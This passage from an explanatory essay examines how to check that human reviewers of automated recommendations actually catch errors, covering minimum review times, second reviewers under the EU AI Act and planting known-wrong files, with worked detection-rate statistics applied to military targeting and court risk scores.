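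A minimum review time guarantees only that the reviewer had time to look at the file. People can do something else until the timer runs out, and software that records how long a file was open doesn't record whether anyone read it. Dane County's commissioners often overrode the tool despite short hearings, so a minimum time may matter less than whether the reviewer has independent information to consider.

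### A second reviewer

The EU's AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm any match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, although governments may waive this for the police. If either reviewer can reject a file, and each independently catches 40 percent of wrong files, together they catch 64 percent. If each also wrongly rejects 2 percent, false rejections rise to about 4 percent.

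It is doubtful that the second person adds that much. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared individuals with two-person crews in simulated flights and found that the crews made about as many automation errors as the individuals, perhaps partly because each person relied on the other to check.

A second reviewer roughly doubles staff costs. The second review quickly becomes less effective if the second reviewer sees the first one's signature, particularly if the first is of higher rank. Organisations can reduce this problem by hiding the first verdict, giving the two reviewers different evidence and sending disagreements to a third person. If the reviewers then never disagree over hundreds of files, someone would need to find out whether the files contain almost no errors or the second review has stopped working.

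### Planting wrong files

One way to test whether reviewers examine the files they approve is to mix in some that are known to be wrong. Airport security agencies already test screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The screener should stop the bag, and the software then reveals that the weapon was not real.

Suppose an auditor plants 50 wrong files among an analyst's ordinary work, and the analyst rejects 20 of them. The estimated detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, is 20/50, or 40 percent. With so few files, luck could have raised or lowered the result. The usual margin of error at the 95 percent level is

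1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.136,

or about 14 percentage points either way. The true detection rate is therefore probably between 26 and 54 percent. That is precise enough to reject a claim that the analyst catches nine mistakes in ten, but not to distinguish an analyst who catches a third from one who catches half. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the auditor would need about 370 planted files.

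The analyst's override rate could not have provided this estimate. If r is the override rate, e the share of real files that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false rejection rate, then

r = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

An organisation that knows only r has one equation with three unknowns. Suppose the analyst rejected 60 of 1,000 real files, an override rate of 6 percent. All of these explanations would fit:

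| Wrong files among 1,000 | Wrong files rejected | Right files rejected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| 105 | 42 | 18 | 40% |
| 300 | 60 | 0 | 20% |
| 100 | 6 | 54 | 6% |

The auditor should also include files known to be right, because an analyst who rejected 40 percent of everything at random would also be expected to reject 20 of the 50 wrong files. Suppose the analyst rejects 1 of 50 right files, so that f is about 2 percent. One can then rearrange the equation to estimate how often the software is wrong:

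e = (r − f) / (d − f) = (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02) ≈ 10.5%.

On these figures, about 105 of the 1,000 real files were wrong and the analyst approved 63 of them. Few organisations have an estimate like this, though they need one to decide whether a reviewer should defer to the software. But the estimate is fragile, because one rejection in 50 is compatible with an actual false rejection rate of 6 percent. At that rate, all 60 overrides could have been mistakes and the estimate of e would fall to zero. An auditor would need to test several hundred right files before relying on the estimate.

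The planted mistakes also have to resemble those the software makes. If an auditor planted only files that name the wrong city, an analyst could catch them all and still approve a school that an old database lists as a barracks. The best sources of realistic examples are mistakes that investigators have already found, which is another reason to share the findings on Minab with the people who approve targets.

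How often mistakes occur also affects how well reviewers catch them. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching images for tools missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. If an auditor plants many wrong files, the analyst may become more alert than usual, and the measured detection rate will overstate the rate on ordinary days. Planting the files could still improve the reviewing, since an analyst who regularly encounters wrong files has a reason to keep looking.

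Planting files takes a lot of staff time, because someone has to write convincing ones and reviewers have to assess cases that don't exist. In targeting it is also dangerous. If the analyst approves a planted file, the system must automatically stop it before it reaches anyone who could carry out the strike. The files should use invented coordinates or sites that the system cannot pass on to a weapon.

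Courts can't put an invented defendant in front of a judge, and it would be wrong to give a judge a false score for a real one. They could test judges on recorded or written cases outside working hours, though judges who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual. Courts could also check a random sample of real printouts for errors after the hearings and see whether the judges had noticed them. This would take longer, because clerical errors may be rare, but it would measure what judges do on an ordinary day. A defendant whose printout was wrong could get a new hearing.

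An audit that uses planted errors stops working when reviewers learn to recognise them, for instance because none of the planted sites appears in any other database. It can also become a formality if a unit's reputation depends on its detection rate, because the officers who run the unit will prefer errors that are easy to spot. Someone outside the unit should therefore write the test files.
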